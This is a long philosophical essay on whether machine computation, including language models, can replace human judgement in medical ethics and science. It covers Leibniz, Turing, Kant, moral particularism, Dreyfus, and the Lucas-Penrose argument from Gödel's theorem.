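# Whether Machine Computation Can Replace Human Judgement in Science and Ethics

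## What does it mean for a machine to replace human judgement?

Philosophers have asked since the seventeenth century whether calculation could do the work of human judgement. The question now matters in practice, because people bring scientific and moral problems to computers every day. In 2026, AI systems prove major theorems, review scientific papers and give moral advice. The debate draws on the philosophy of mind and of science, on ethics, and on psychologists' comparisons of experts with formulas. Much of it gets stuck because "replace" can mean several different things.

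A hospital ethics committee advises when doctors, patients and families disagree about treatment. In one case, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attacks has chest pain and refuses all help. He is distressed, but he knows who and where he is and what day it is. His wife wants the doctors to treat him anyway. An AI system, given his file, recommends that the doctors respect his refusal once they have made sure he understands the danger, as the committee's wisest member would have. In another case, a journal editor has two referees who disagree about a manuscript. An AI system recommends rejection because the experiment cannot rule out a rival explanation of its result, an objection the journal's best referee would also have raised. If both recommendations are right, is anything still missing?

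Researchers have tried something close to the medical half of this story. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of five physicians and three AI models, since overtaken by newer ones, on 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' right to decide for themselves. One case concerned a 79-year-old with chest pain who turned an ambulance crew away. At first the models matched the physicians' majority answer on only 22 to 27 of the 44 cases. After the team reworked its instructions, the models matched it on 38 to 40. They then scored 0.73 to 0.82 against the majority on kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The physicians scored 0.77 among themselves.

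Those final figures overstate how well the models did, because the team kept adjusting until the mismatches stopped falling, and counted the mismatches on the same 44 cases. One adjustment changed the question about a nine-year-old who breaks her elbow at school and needs surgery that can wait. When the researchers asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Google's Gemini answered yes, in the child's best interest. When they asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", it answered no, because a parent must consent. Another AI model had written the new wording at a researcher's request, but that wording already named consent as an issue, and identifying the issue that decides a case is a large part of an ethics committee's job.

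Somewhat newer models do not always agree with one another either. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 medical dilemmas and found that two models gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. One small, older model that rarely said yes probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The study had no reference answers, which would seem to require more human judgement, so it cannot show which model was right when two of them differed.

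### Judgement, algorithms and delegation

Judgement here means reaching a verdict on a particular case by weighing considerations when no agreed rule settles how much each one counts. The committee has rules, including one that a competent adult may refuse treatment. But no rule fixes how much pain and fear it takes to undermine competence, or how hard a doctor may press a frightened man to change his mind. The editor's journal requires sound methods, but somebody still has to decide whether this gap in the experiment is fatal.

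An algorithm is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs by steps a machine can carry out. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared a digital computer to a clerk who works from a book of rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". How sharply an algorithm contrasts with judgement depends on whether its steps were written by people or learned from data, although Turing's comparison makes the contrast look very sharp.

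With hand-written rules, a programmer states every step, such as recording a patient's refusal as valid if the patient is an adult, is oriented and can repeat the risks back. A statistical formula has a simple fixed form, with numbers estimated from past cases. It might give points for age, blood pressure and earlier heart attacks, then convert the total into a probability of dying within a month, and anyone can redo the calculation. In a learned model such as a neural network, an automatic training process adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and even the builders cannot simply inspect those numbers to see why a given input led to a given output. Turing allowed that engineers might build a machine that worked without being able to describe properly how it worked. An argument that nobody could ever write down the rules of good judgement therefore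 counts against hand-written rules but does not settle what a learned model can do.

To build a language model, developers split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) expresses this prediction as a probability P(w<sub>t+1</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t</sub>), which the model computes for every token that might come next. When the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise it. Further training teaches the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. People write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and the training favours the answers they prefer. In mathematics and programming, where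 software can check a result, training can also reward answers that pass the check. To produce an answer, such as the advice about the man with chest pain, the system computes the probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many recent models write out lengthy working before they give the answer.

Delegating a question means letting another person or a machine settle it, whereas consulting means considering their answer and settling the question oneself. When a hospital committee asks a machine about a patient, it consults the machine if its members discuss the answer and come to agree with it. If the chair simply forwards the answer to the ward, the committee has delegated the decision. The patient's wife may receive an identical letter in both cases.

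### From Leibniz to the 1970s

In *The True Method*, a manuscript of about 1677, Leibniz asked why proof had succeeded only in mathematics, while people who claimed to prove things in morality, law and medicine either went wrong or failed to persuade. His explanation was that mathematical results are easy to test. For example, someone with no insight into the problem can check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 by "casting out nines" instead of counting out pebbles. This means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit is left. 1,677 reduces to 3 and 365 to 5. Three times five is 15, which reduces to 6, and so does 612,105. The test misses some errors, such as two swapped digits, but a mismatch always means a mistake.

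Leibniz wanted symbols for every thought that would be as exact as numerals, so that a doubt about a conclusion in any field could be answered with "Let us calculate, sir" and settled with pen and ink. Couturat showed in *The Logic of Leibniz* (1901, English translation 2012) that Leibniz regarded arithmetic and algebra as mere samples of this future language. He most wanted it for subjects like metaphysics and ethics, where the imagination has no figures or numbers to rely on.

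Leibniz also limited the method to what reasoning can establish from the information given, which experience would have to supply. Elsewhere he went further, writing that where certainty is out of reach, reasons have to be weighed, not counted. Nobody had yet built the scales for this, he wrote, though the jurists had come closest. Dascal, in *The Balance of Reason*, finds that Leibniz pictured reason both as a calculation that ends a dispute and as a pair of scales that tips to one side without proving anything. Dascal adds that before any logic can start, whoever judges a dispute has to separate the relevant from the irrelevant and fill the gaps in what each side has said, which he thinks no formal method can do. In the case of the broken elbow, rewording the question did this for Gemini.

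Turing proposed judging a machine by its conversation rather than by the reasoning behind it. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Turing guessed that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

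Machines have passed at least one version of the Turing test. In experiments described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, people chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the five-minute limit made the test too easy for the machine. They ran 37 games with no limit, and only one interrogator took the machine for the human. But they used GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, so the weaker model may explain the result as much as the extra time does. When the San Diego researchers allowed fifteen minutes and used the newer GPT-5, interrogators correctly identified the machine in 41 per cent of games, which is still worse than guessing.

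The ethics committee can't conclude from this result that a machine would give good advice, because a machine can be very hard to tell from a person and still give poor advice about a heart patient. Also, GPT-4.5 did so well only when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

By the 1970s some writers worried that machines were already replacing human judgement. After the leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the Vietnam War, Hannah Arendt complained in 1971 that the war's planners had calculated when they should have used judgement. She thought chance played too large a part in human affairs for formulas to govern them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew the same contrast when he subtitled a 1976 book "From Judgment to Calculation".

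### Outputs, process and role

A machine might replace a committee member by giving the same outputs, by reaching them in the same way, or by filling the same role.

Kappa measures how well two sets of outputs agree, and Turing's game tests whether a machine's conversation matches a person's. Sometimes matching output is all anyone wants. An editor who needs the sums in a table checked does not care what checks them. But people can only compare outputs on cases they have already tried. Two procedures that agree on 40 cases out of 44 may disagree on the next one, and knowing how each works is the best guide to where they will disagree.

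Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people and language models reach similar verdicts by very different processes. A person perceives a situation, remembers others like it, cares how things turn out and notices being unsure. A language model generates one token after another from learned probabilities, and they conclude that it forms no beliefs, however large it is. Their account of the token-by-token loop is accurate, but their conclusion seems too quick. The loop alone does not show how the model computes those probabilities, and training on checked answers rewards being correct as well as sounding likely. A different process also need not be a worse one. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson wanted a machine to feel its sonnet as well as write it, and Turing replied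 that by that standard nobody could be sure that other people think. He pointed out that people ordinarily use an oral examination to find out whether somebody understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

Replacing human judgement can also mean taking over the judge's role, which includes giving reasons, reconsidering when someone objects, and answering for the decision. The patient's wife can ask the committee why it sided with her husband. If she tells it something new, for instance that he said last week he wanted to live to see a grandchild, it must reconsider. If the advice was careless, identifiable people must answer for it. Likewise, the editor signs the rejection letter, and the author can appeal. A language model can do some of this, since it gives reasons on request and will reconsider when somebody objects. But its stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict,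 which is also true of people, and it may yield to a bad objection as readily as to a good one. Better models might fix both faults. It is harder for a model to answer for the decision, because it has no job to lose and nobody can sue it. The hospital can accept the liability, but it would then be answering for a verdict that the model reached.

### Cannot, worse, ought not

People who want humans to keep making some judgements may be claiming that machines cannot judge, that machines judge worse than people, or that machines ought not to judge even where they judge well. Each claim needs a different kind of support.

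The claim that machines *cannot* judge is a claim about what is possible. It needs an argument about the nature of judgement or of computation, because even after a long list of failures, the next machine may succeed. One clear success can refute the claim, provided both sides have agreed to test judgement by its outputs. Someone who defines judgement by the process behind it will also want to know how the machine produced the output.

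The claim that machines judge *worse* than people is about particular machines and people at a particular time. Researchers test it by giving both the same cases and scoring their answers. This is easiest where there is an outcome measure, an independent fact such as survival or reoffending. Medical ethics has no such measure, so Mugu and colleagues scored their models against the majority of the physicians. A machine can match the majority on such a test but never beat it, because every disagreement counts as an error, even when the machine is right and the doctors are wrong.

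To say that machines *ought not* to judge is to make a moral claim, that some decisions are non-delegable, meaning that a person must make them however good the alternative is. If a pollster's election forecasts were always right, few people would conclude that the country could stop voting, since part of the point of an election is that the citizens choose. Those who think machines ought not to decide about the man with chest pain believe that his case is like an election in this way. They may be wrong, but showing that would take an argument about rights and responsibility, because their objection doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is.

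Progress in AI therefore bears directly on the claims that a machine cannot replace human judgement or would judge worse, but it doesn't change the principle behind the claim that a machine ought not to. It can still make that principle harder to defend. If the machine's advice kept more patients alive than the committee's did, leaving the decision to humans would mean more deaths, and defenders of the principle would have to explain what justified them.

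In ordinary conversation, people confuse the three claims. A doctor who says that a machine can't decide whether to let a man refuse treatment often means that it shouldn't. When a better model is built, the doctor seems to have lost the argument, although nobody has answered the objection. Developers make the opposite mistake when they show that a model outscores physicians on test cases and conclude that hospitals should let it decide.

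## Can good judgement be written down as rules?

Philosophers since Aristotle have given good reasons to think that judgement is not codifiable, meaning that nobody could state it in advance as a finite set of rules that settle new cases. People often conclude that a machine cannot judge, because it can only follow rules, but the case for this step is much weaker. Philosophy Now's *Mathematics Morality and Machines* makes this argument about the card game bridge, where the best players have something beyond memory, inference and knowledge of the rules.

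### The regress of rules

Kant defined judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that any general rule for doing this would itself take judgement to apply.

Extra rules can remove a lot of doubt about how to apply a rule, but whoever applies the last one has to do so without a rule for applying it. In the case of the man with chest pain who refuses help, the hospital requires doctors to respect a competent adult's refusal, so the doctor has to decide whether this frightened man is competent. The hospital could add a rule that patients are competent if they understand the danger. If the man then says "I know, I could die" and turns his face to the wall, the doctor has to decide whether he understands. A third rule might require him to explain the risk in his own words, but someone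 would still have to decide whether "my heart's packing up" is enough of an explanation.

Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that "can be practised only, and cannot be taught". Physicians, judges and rulers may know the rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them, because they lack either the talent or enough practice with examples. Kant thought examples sharpen judgement, and called them its "go-cart", a wheeled frame that supports a child learning to walk. But he also thought they rarely fit a rule exactly and get people into the habit of using rules as mere formulas.

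The regress still comes up in discussions of AI. An article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* argues that somebody must always interpret and apply a rule. It says programmers like to think of ethics as rules because they can turn rules into code. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of lecture notes, shows the same problem with the ordinary word "chair". A definition that requires legs and a back excludes beanbag chairs, while one that covers anything people sit on includes bicycle seats.

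The regress proves that something has to apply a rule without consulting a further rule, but not that this must be a person. When a processor adds two numbers, its circuits produce the sum without looking up how to apply the rule for addition. The regress is more of a problem for software that depends on words like "competent". A programmer can write "if the patient is competent, record the refusal", but a nurse then has to judge whether the patient is competent and tick the box.

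In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein raised a deeper difficulty that affects even rules that seem perfectly clear. A teacher trains a pupil to add 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may interpret the explanation in an unexpected way too.

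McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, still thinks we are right to be confident that a normal pupil will write 1002. But he denies that a rule working like clockwork in the pupil's head justifies this confidence. People go on in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic rests on this shared sense, he argues, a moral verdict is not arbitrary just because nobody can state a formula for it.

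As an argument against machines, though, this would imply that a pocket calculator can't go on to 1002, and it can. The calculator's output may well count as adding only because people have a practice of adding, but the calculator still gets the right answer.

### Practical wisdom

Aristotle held that generalisations about how to act are true only for the most part, and that a person has to perceive what a particular situation requires. Practical wisdom is the developed ability to do this well. McDowell builds on Aristotle, using kindness as his example. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right to something, even though giving it to them will upset somebody else. To be reliably kind, a person must therefore also recognise when fairness matters more than feelings. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one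 virtue without the others, and that virtue is a single sensitivity to what situations require.

A woman might, for example, have to choose between going to a pleasant party and comforting a friend in trouble. Either the party's appeal or the friend's trouble could move her to act, and her good judgement consists in seeing that the friend's trouble is what matters. McDowell denies that anyone could rank concerns in advance in a way that would identify the one that matters in every situation. However carefully people draw up a moral code, they will meet cases where applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong, even though they have not changed their minds about anything. Thomas Kuhn had already made a similar argument about how scientists choose between rival theories.

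McDowell expects an unprejudiced reader to find this obvious, and anyone who has had to apply a set of regulations will probably agree. But that doesn't prove it, because a critic can always reply that the code was too short and that a longer one would have covered the awkward case.

McDowell also doubts that good people always weigh reasons against each other. On his view, when a brave person stays to help, the danger gives them no reason to leave, not even a weaker one, though in another situation it would. If that's right, the importance of a fact can change completely from one case to the next.

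### Pleasure in a gift and pleasure in cruelty

Jonathan Dancy made this idea the centre of moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. Its opponents, the generalists, think it does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy argues that the same feature can make one act better and another worse, and make no difference to a third. He calls this the holism of reasons.

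If a woman gives her brother a book and he enjoys it, his pleasure counts in favour of the gift. But when a boy enjoys tormenting a cat, his pleasure makes the act worse. It isn't a small point in the act's favour that is outweighed by the cat's pain. If pleasure always counted in favour of an act, the tormenting would become slightly less bad each time another boy joined in and enjoyed it.

Evidence works the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But Dancy imagines someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red to this person, that is a reason for them to believe it is blue.

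Holism rules out the simplest scoring formulas. Let P be 1 if someone gets pleasure from an act and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the act is cruel and 0 if not. A formula that adds up points, with positive numbers a and b as the weights, would be

score = aP − bC

Here pleasure adds a points to every act, including the cruel ones. One more term corrects this:

score = aP − bC − 2aPC

Pleasure adds *a* to an act's score. If the act is cruel, pleasure also subtracts 2*a*, so it lowers the score by *a* overall. A computer can easily apply a rule like this, in which the same reason counts for some acts and against others.

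Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever discuss a similar repair in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). If goodness is non-malicious pleasure, then whether a pleasure is good depends on the context, but a single principle still covers every case. Holism, the view that a consideration's moral relevance can change with context, is therefore compatible with writing morality down as principles.

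Dancy replies that each repair leaves further exceptions. A promise gives me a reason to act, unless I promised something immoral, or somebody forced me to promise, and so on with no obvious stopping point. He thinks even a finished list would mix facts that are reasons with facts that only allow something else to be a reason. For example, the fact that nobody forced me to promise is not itself a reason to keep my word, but it allows the promise to be one. This distinction seems right, and it matters for explaining why an act is wrong. But a programmer who only wants the right verdict can put both kinds of fact into the formula without distinguishing them.

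If the list never ended, the programmer could not write it down. Particularists tend to hold that no finite formula can take all the reasons in a case and return the verdict. According to Ridge and McKeever, the philosopher Selim Berker has objected that if there is no finite way in which reasons combine, particularists cannot explain what it means for a fact to "count in favour" of an act. Particularists dispute this. But Dancy himself allows that generalists may eventually reach a complicated specification to which nobody can think of a counterexample, so his examples do not show that the list is endless.

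### How experts choose

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, approached the question by looking at how people acquire skills. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he describes how people learn chess, drawing on an account by his brother Stuart. Beginners follow rules about counting pieces and controlling the centre of the board. With experience, they start to notice features that depend on the whole position, such as weakness on the king's side. Later they learn to set goals, and then to see at once which features matter. A grandmaster looks at the board and the right move comes to mind.

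Critics replied that the grandmaster must be following rules unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to arguing that a cyclist who once needed training wheels must now be using invisible ones. The comparison is good, but it shows only that the critics had no right to assume the hidden rules were there. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) admit in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that the idea of unconscious rule-following is "not provably mistaken". Their other evidence came from expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from interviews with specialists. These programs had failed to match real experts wherever anyone could check their performance.

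### From no rulebook to no machine

If Kant, McDowell and Dreyfus are right, nobody could write a complete rulebook for good judgement. Turing considered in 1950 whether that would rule out machines. He agreed that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a faulty traffic light could show both. The driver may decide that stopping is safest, but stopping may cause another problem later.

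Turing was answering the argument that if people ran their lives by a definite set of rules of conduct, they would be no better than machines. It concludes that because people have no such rules, they are not machines. This is like arguing that if it had rained the street would be wet, and it has not rained, so the street is dry, even though someone may have washed it.

Turing suspected that the argument confused *rules of conduct* with *laws of behaviour*. Rules of conduct, in his sense, are instructions that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person with no complete set of rules of conduct may still obey laws of behaviour at every moment, and Turing thought this would make the person a kind of machine. He also argued that failing to find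 such laws would not prove that there were none. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried.

A neural network can have laws of behaviour without any rules of conduct. *An alternative account of moral skill* describes one that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. The picture enters through 4,096 input cells, each with 80 connections to the next layer. Each connection strengthens or weakens part of the signal, and the resulting pattern in the second layer activates a single cell for happiness or another emotion. Nobody gave the network a rule for what a happy face looks like, and the essay proposes that people's moral skill works in a similar way. Researchers have also trained models to take in any text and return a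 moral verdict on it. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) audited that work and criticised the whole attempt to automate ethical decisions, though not on the grounds that such models are impossible to build.

A trained network is a finite set of instructions that settles new cases, so if one judged well, judgement would be codifiable in a strict sense. But the instructions would be a huge number of multiplications and additions, and none of them would refer to patients or promises. A doctor could not follow them or cite one as a reason. Such a network would not disprove McDowell's claim that there is no principle from which a good person could deduce what to do.

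Dreyfus saw that neural networks escaped much of his objection, because they learned from examples, as he thought people did, and nobody had to state a theory of the subject first. When networks came back into fashion in the 1980s, he compared himself and his brother to Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, who comes out of a manhole holding a red flag just as a crowd of revolutionaries sweeps past.

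### Picking up a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularism from the fact that people learn moral words from examples. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they describe someone who hears that an act broke a promise and thinks it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, so the act seems right, and later that many more people died as a result, so it seems wrong again. The verdict changes each time in response to facts that anyone could state without using moral words.

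A child hears people call a limited number of acts "wrong" and then applies the word to acts that nobody has mentioned. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the child must have picked up a pattern that connects the ordinary facts about an act to whether it is wrong. If wrong acts had nothing in common, the examples would not help the child judge a new one. The pattern may be one that nobody can put into words. Ridge and McKeever point out that an English speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar has rules.

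Some particularists deny that there is such a pattern. They hold that morality is "shapeless": the acts that a moral word correctly describes have no natural feature in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that this breaks the link between what a thing is like and which words apply to it. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012) offers a limited defence of the shapeless view against their objection.

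Particularists have another account of what the child learns. Dancy compares it to learning the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", though Dancy thinks these uses need not share a core meaning. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences that cruelty can make, and can recognise a new one. McDowell adds that it would be very odd if a child could work out, from a few lessons, a formula that no adult can state. A simpler explanation is that the lessons change what the child finds similar, which they can do because teacher and child share a human nature and a way of life.

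This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the child must have learned a principle, but it is less useful for ruling out machines. A finite number of lessons changes a child's finite brain so that the child responds well to new cases. Particularists would need to explain why training could not do the same to some other physical system. If they say there is no pattern at all, not even one too complicated to state, it is hard to explain why children do better than chance. They can instead say that only creatures with human feelings and needs can pick up the pattern, but that is a prediction about what machines will do, and it could turn out to be false.

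Dreyfus and Dreyfus made roughly this prediction. They retold what they called a legend about an army that trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs from the original sets, including ones it had not seen in training, but failed completely on a new batch. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, who agreed with his teacher only up to 1000, the network gave the expected answers until it met the new batch. They also pointed out that two networks could agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones. They concluded that a network would need the size, structure and upbringing of a human brain to share people's sense of which things are similar, though they thought networks might still succeed at something like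 chess.

The warning about hidden differences still holds, because passing a test doesn't show which pattern a model has learned. But the brothers seem to have been too pessimistic about how much networks' judgements would differ. In the 2026 comparison on medical dilemmas, two language models agreed about four times in five, where two tossed coins would agree half the time. That is well short of consensus, but far from the arbitrary disagreement the brothers expected. None of these models had a human body or childhood, but they had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which may have taught them some of what people learn from an upbringing. Whether the models judge or only imitate judgement is a separate dispute.

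### Can't and shouldn't

*Ethics beyond Computation: Why We Can't (and Shouldn't) Replace Human Moral Judgment with Algorithms* asks whether "morality algorithms" can capture the structure of moral reasoning, and whether people should rely on them for decisions. One such algorithm would decide whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. The article appeared in *Persons Without Qualities* (Davis and Scherz, 2019), a special issue of the journal *Social Research*.

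The article sides with Aristotle on whether algorithms can deliberate morally. It argues that much of what goes into moral deliberation cannot be quantified, including the context, the relevant features of the situation and the right standard for judging it. This is a serious objection to a crash algorithm, whose designers must decide beforehand what to measure and how to score it. It has less force against a language model, because someone can describe the frightened patient to it in ordinary English without first giving his dignity a score. The model does turn the words into numbers, but those numbers are not a designer's list of what matters morally. Someone still has to write the description, and can easily leave out the remark about the grandchild that would have changed the verdict.

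The article's discussion of whether people should rely on algorithms distinguishes acting by formula from acting on an understanding of what is good or justified. This distinction doesn't depend on whether judgement can be written down as rules. A person who followed a perfect rulebook without understanding why it was right would still be acting by formula, and so would someone who obeyed a learned model in the same way.

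So the hospital could not replace its ethics committee with a rulebook, or with software that follows one. Sooner or later a patient would arrive whose case the rulebook's writers had not imagined, and somebody would have to notice that the rule did not fit. The argument from rules gives much less reason to think that a learned model could never advise the hospital well. But the hospital could not find out how the model would treat the next patient by reading through its rules. It would have to test the model on many cases, including strange ones, and even then it could not be sure that the model would treat the next patient as its earlier answers suggested.

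## Does Gödel's theorem put human reasoning beyond computation?

Engineers can train a neural network without writing down any rules of judgement, but the trained network is still an algorithm. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem that limits what any algorithm can prove about whole numbers. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that the human mind escapes this limit and so cannot be a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they are right, machines can never do everything that minds do. Most logicians who have studied the argument think it fails.

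### A true sentence with no proof

A formal system has axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A machine can check every step of a proof in such a system. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about zero, addition and multiplication, and a principle for proving that something holds for every whole number. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

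Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for every consistent formal system F that can do simple arithmetic, there is a true sentence about whole numbers, G(F), that F cannot prove.

To build G(F), Gödel gave every formula a number, much as a computer stores text as digits. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too. A calculation can then check whether one number encodes a proof of the formula that another number encodes, and F can express this check in arithmetic.

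Gödel also needed a sentence that refers to itself. Some formulas have a blank, x, that takes a number, as in "x is even". To diagonalise such a formula is to put the formula's own number in its blank. Now consider this formula:

A(x): F has no proof of the diagonalisation of formula number x.

If A(x) has the number a, then diagonalising it gives:

A(a): F has no proof of the diagonalisation of formula number a.

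But the diagonalisation of formula number a is A(a) itself. So A(a) is true exactly when F has no proof of it, and this sentence is G(F).

Suppose F proved G(F). That proof could be checked by a calculation within F, so F would also prove that G(F) has a proof. But G(F) is equivalent to the claim that it has no proof in F, so F would contradict itself. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

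### From arithmetic to the mind

For any program that outputs statements of arithmetic, logicians can find a formal system that proves those statements and whatever follows from them. This applies to a neural network as much as to hand-written rules. The argument against machines then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a machine M can produce exactly the truths of arithmetic that a human mind can establish.
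2. M's output matches the theorems of some formal system F.
3. F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, because human reasoning is consistent and can do simple arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F), so M cannot produce it.
5. We can see that G(F) is true.
6. So the mind can do something that M cannot.
7. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so no machine equals the human mind.

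An engineer might respond by adding G(F) to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas replied that the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own. So does a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically, because it must follow some finite rule for adding them. Turing had objected that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas agreed, and allowed that machines might do better than people at nearly everything. He wanted to show that mind and machine are different, and even a trivial difference was enough for that.

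### Do we see that G(F) is true?

Critics mostly attack step 5. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if F is consistent*, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which is impossible if F is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the formula that expresses its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

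Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers what would follow if a sound formal system F, one that proves only truths, captured people's reasoning. They could follow Gödel's proof and see that G(F) is true if F is consistent, but they could not see that F is consistent. To do better than the machine, a person has to establish that F is consistent, and if F is very complicated there is no reason to think that anyone can. Hilary Putnam had raised this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

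Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) shows how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent. He takes Peano arithmetic and adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. If the hypothesis were false, a long enough calculation would reveal it and the system would contradict itself. So anyone who knows that the system is consistent also knows that the hypothesis is true. Nobody knew that until November 2026, when mathematicians confirmed an AI-assisted proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). A mind that could recognise every consistent system could settle every conjecture of this kind. No machine can do that, so anyone who starts by assuming that the mind has this power has already assumed that it can do more than any machine.

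Penrose argued in 1994 that if a formal system F captured our mathematical reasoning, we could see that F is sound, because its axioms would be obviously true and we would never rely on rules that we found dubious. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of a whole brain. Its "rules" could then be as complicated as a neural network, and people might reason with them reliably without being able to check them.

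In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) accepted that such an algorithm was logically possible but thought it far-fetched. Our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics, so he could not see how natural selection would have produced an algorithm for it. He thought selection had instead favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. This seems less convincing now that AI systems prove major theorems, because nobody wrote an algorithm for advanced mathematics into those systems and training produced one. They may still be unable to prove everything that a human mathematician could ever prove, but they make it seem fairly ordinary for such an algorithm to arise without being designed.

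Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it has no unprovable Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, since they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. That is a fair description of people, but a machine can be fallible in the same way. A language model asserts many false things and often withdraws them when challenged. Lucas thought the theorem would still apply to a machine that corrected itself. But to outdo that machine, a person would have to know that what remained after all the corrections was consistent, which is the same difficulty as before.

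### Being a machine without knowing which

Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003), raised another possibility, which Gödel had also noticed, that the mind might be a machine but be unable to discover which one. Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that he was offering a way to refute any claim that the mind is a particular machine, and that his opponent had to name the machine first. This makes the contest too easy to win, because the opponent can be right that the mind is a machine without being able to say which one.

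Logicians have since made the point precise. K stands for everything an idealised human mind could prove, and F<sub>e</sub> for everything machine number e could prove. The symbol ∃e means "there is a machine e such that", and K in front of a statement means the mind can prove it. Koellner uses a theory that very generously assumes the mind knows every truth of logic and never proves anything false. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson proved which claims are compatible with this theory.

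| Claim | In symbols | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine equals the mind | ∃e (K = F<sub>e</sub>) | Yes |
| The mind can know that some machine equals it | K ∃e (K = F<sub>e</sub>) | Yes |
| The mind can know of a particular machine that it equals the mind | ∃e K (K = F<sub>e</sub>) | No |

Lucas's reasoning rules out only the claim in the bottom row, but people who believe the mind is a machine need only the claim in the top row.

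Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems it can never solve, or both. To see why, suppose that some machine can prove exactly what the idealised mind can prove, and that the mind proves only truths. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is some truth of arithmetic that the machine cannot prove, so the mind cannot prove it either. The mind also cannot prove its denial, because the denial is false, so no human proof could ever settle the problem.

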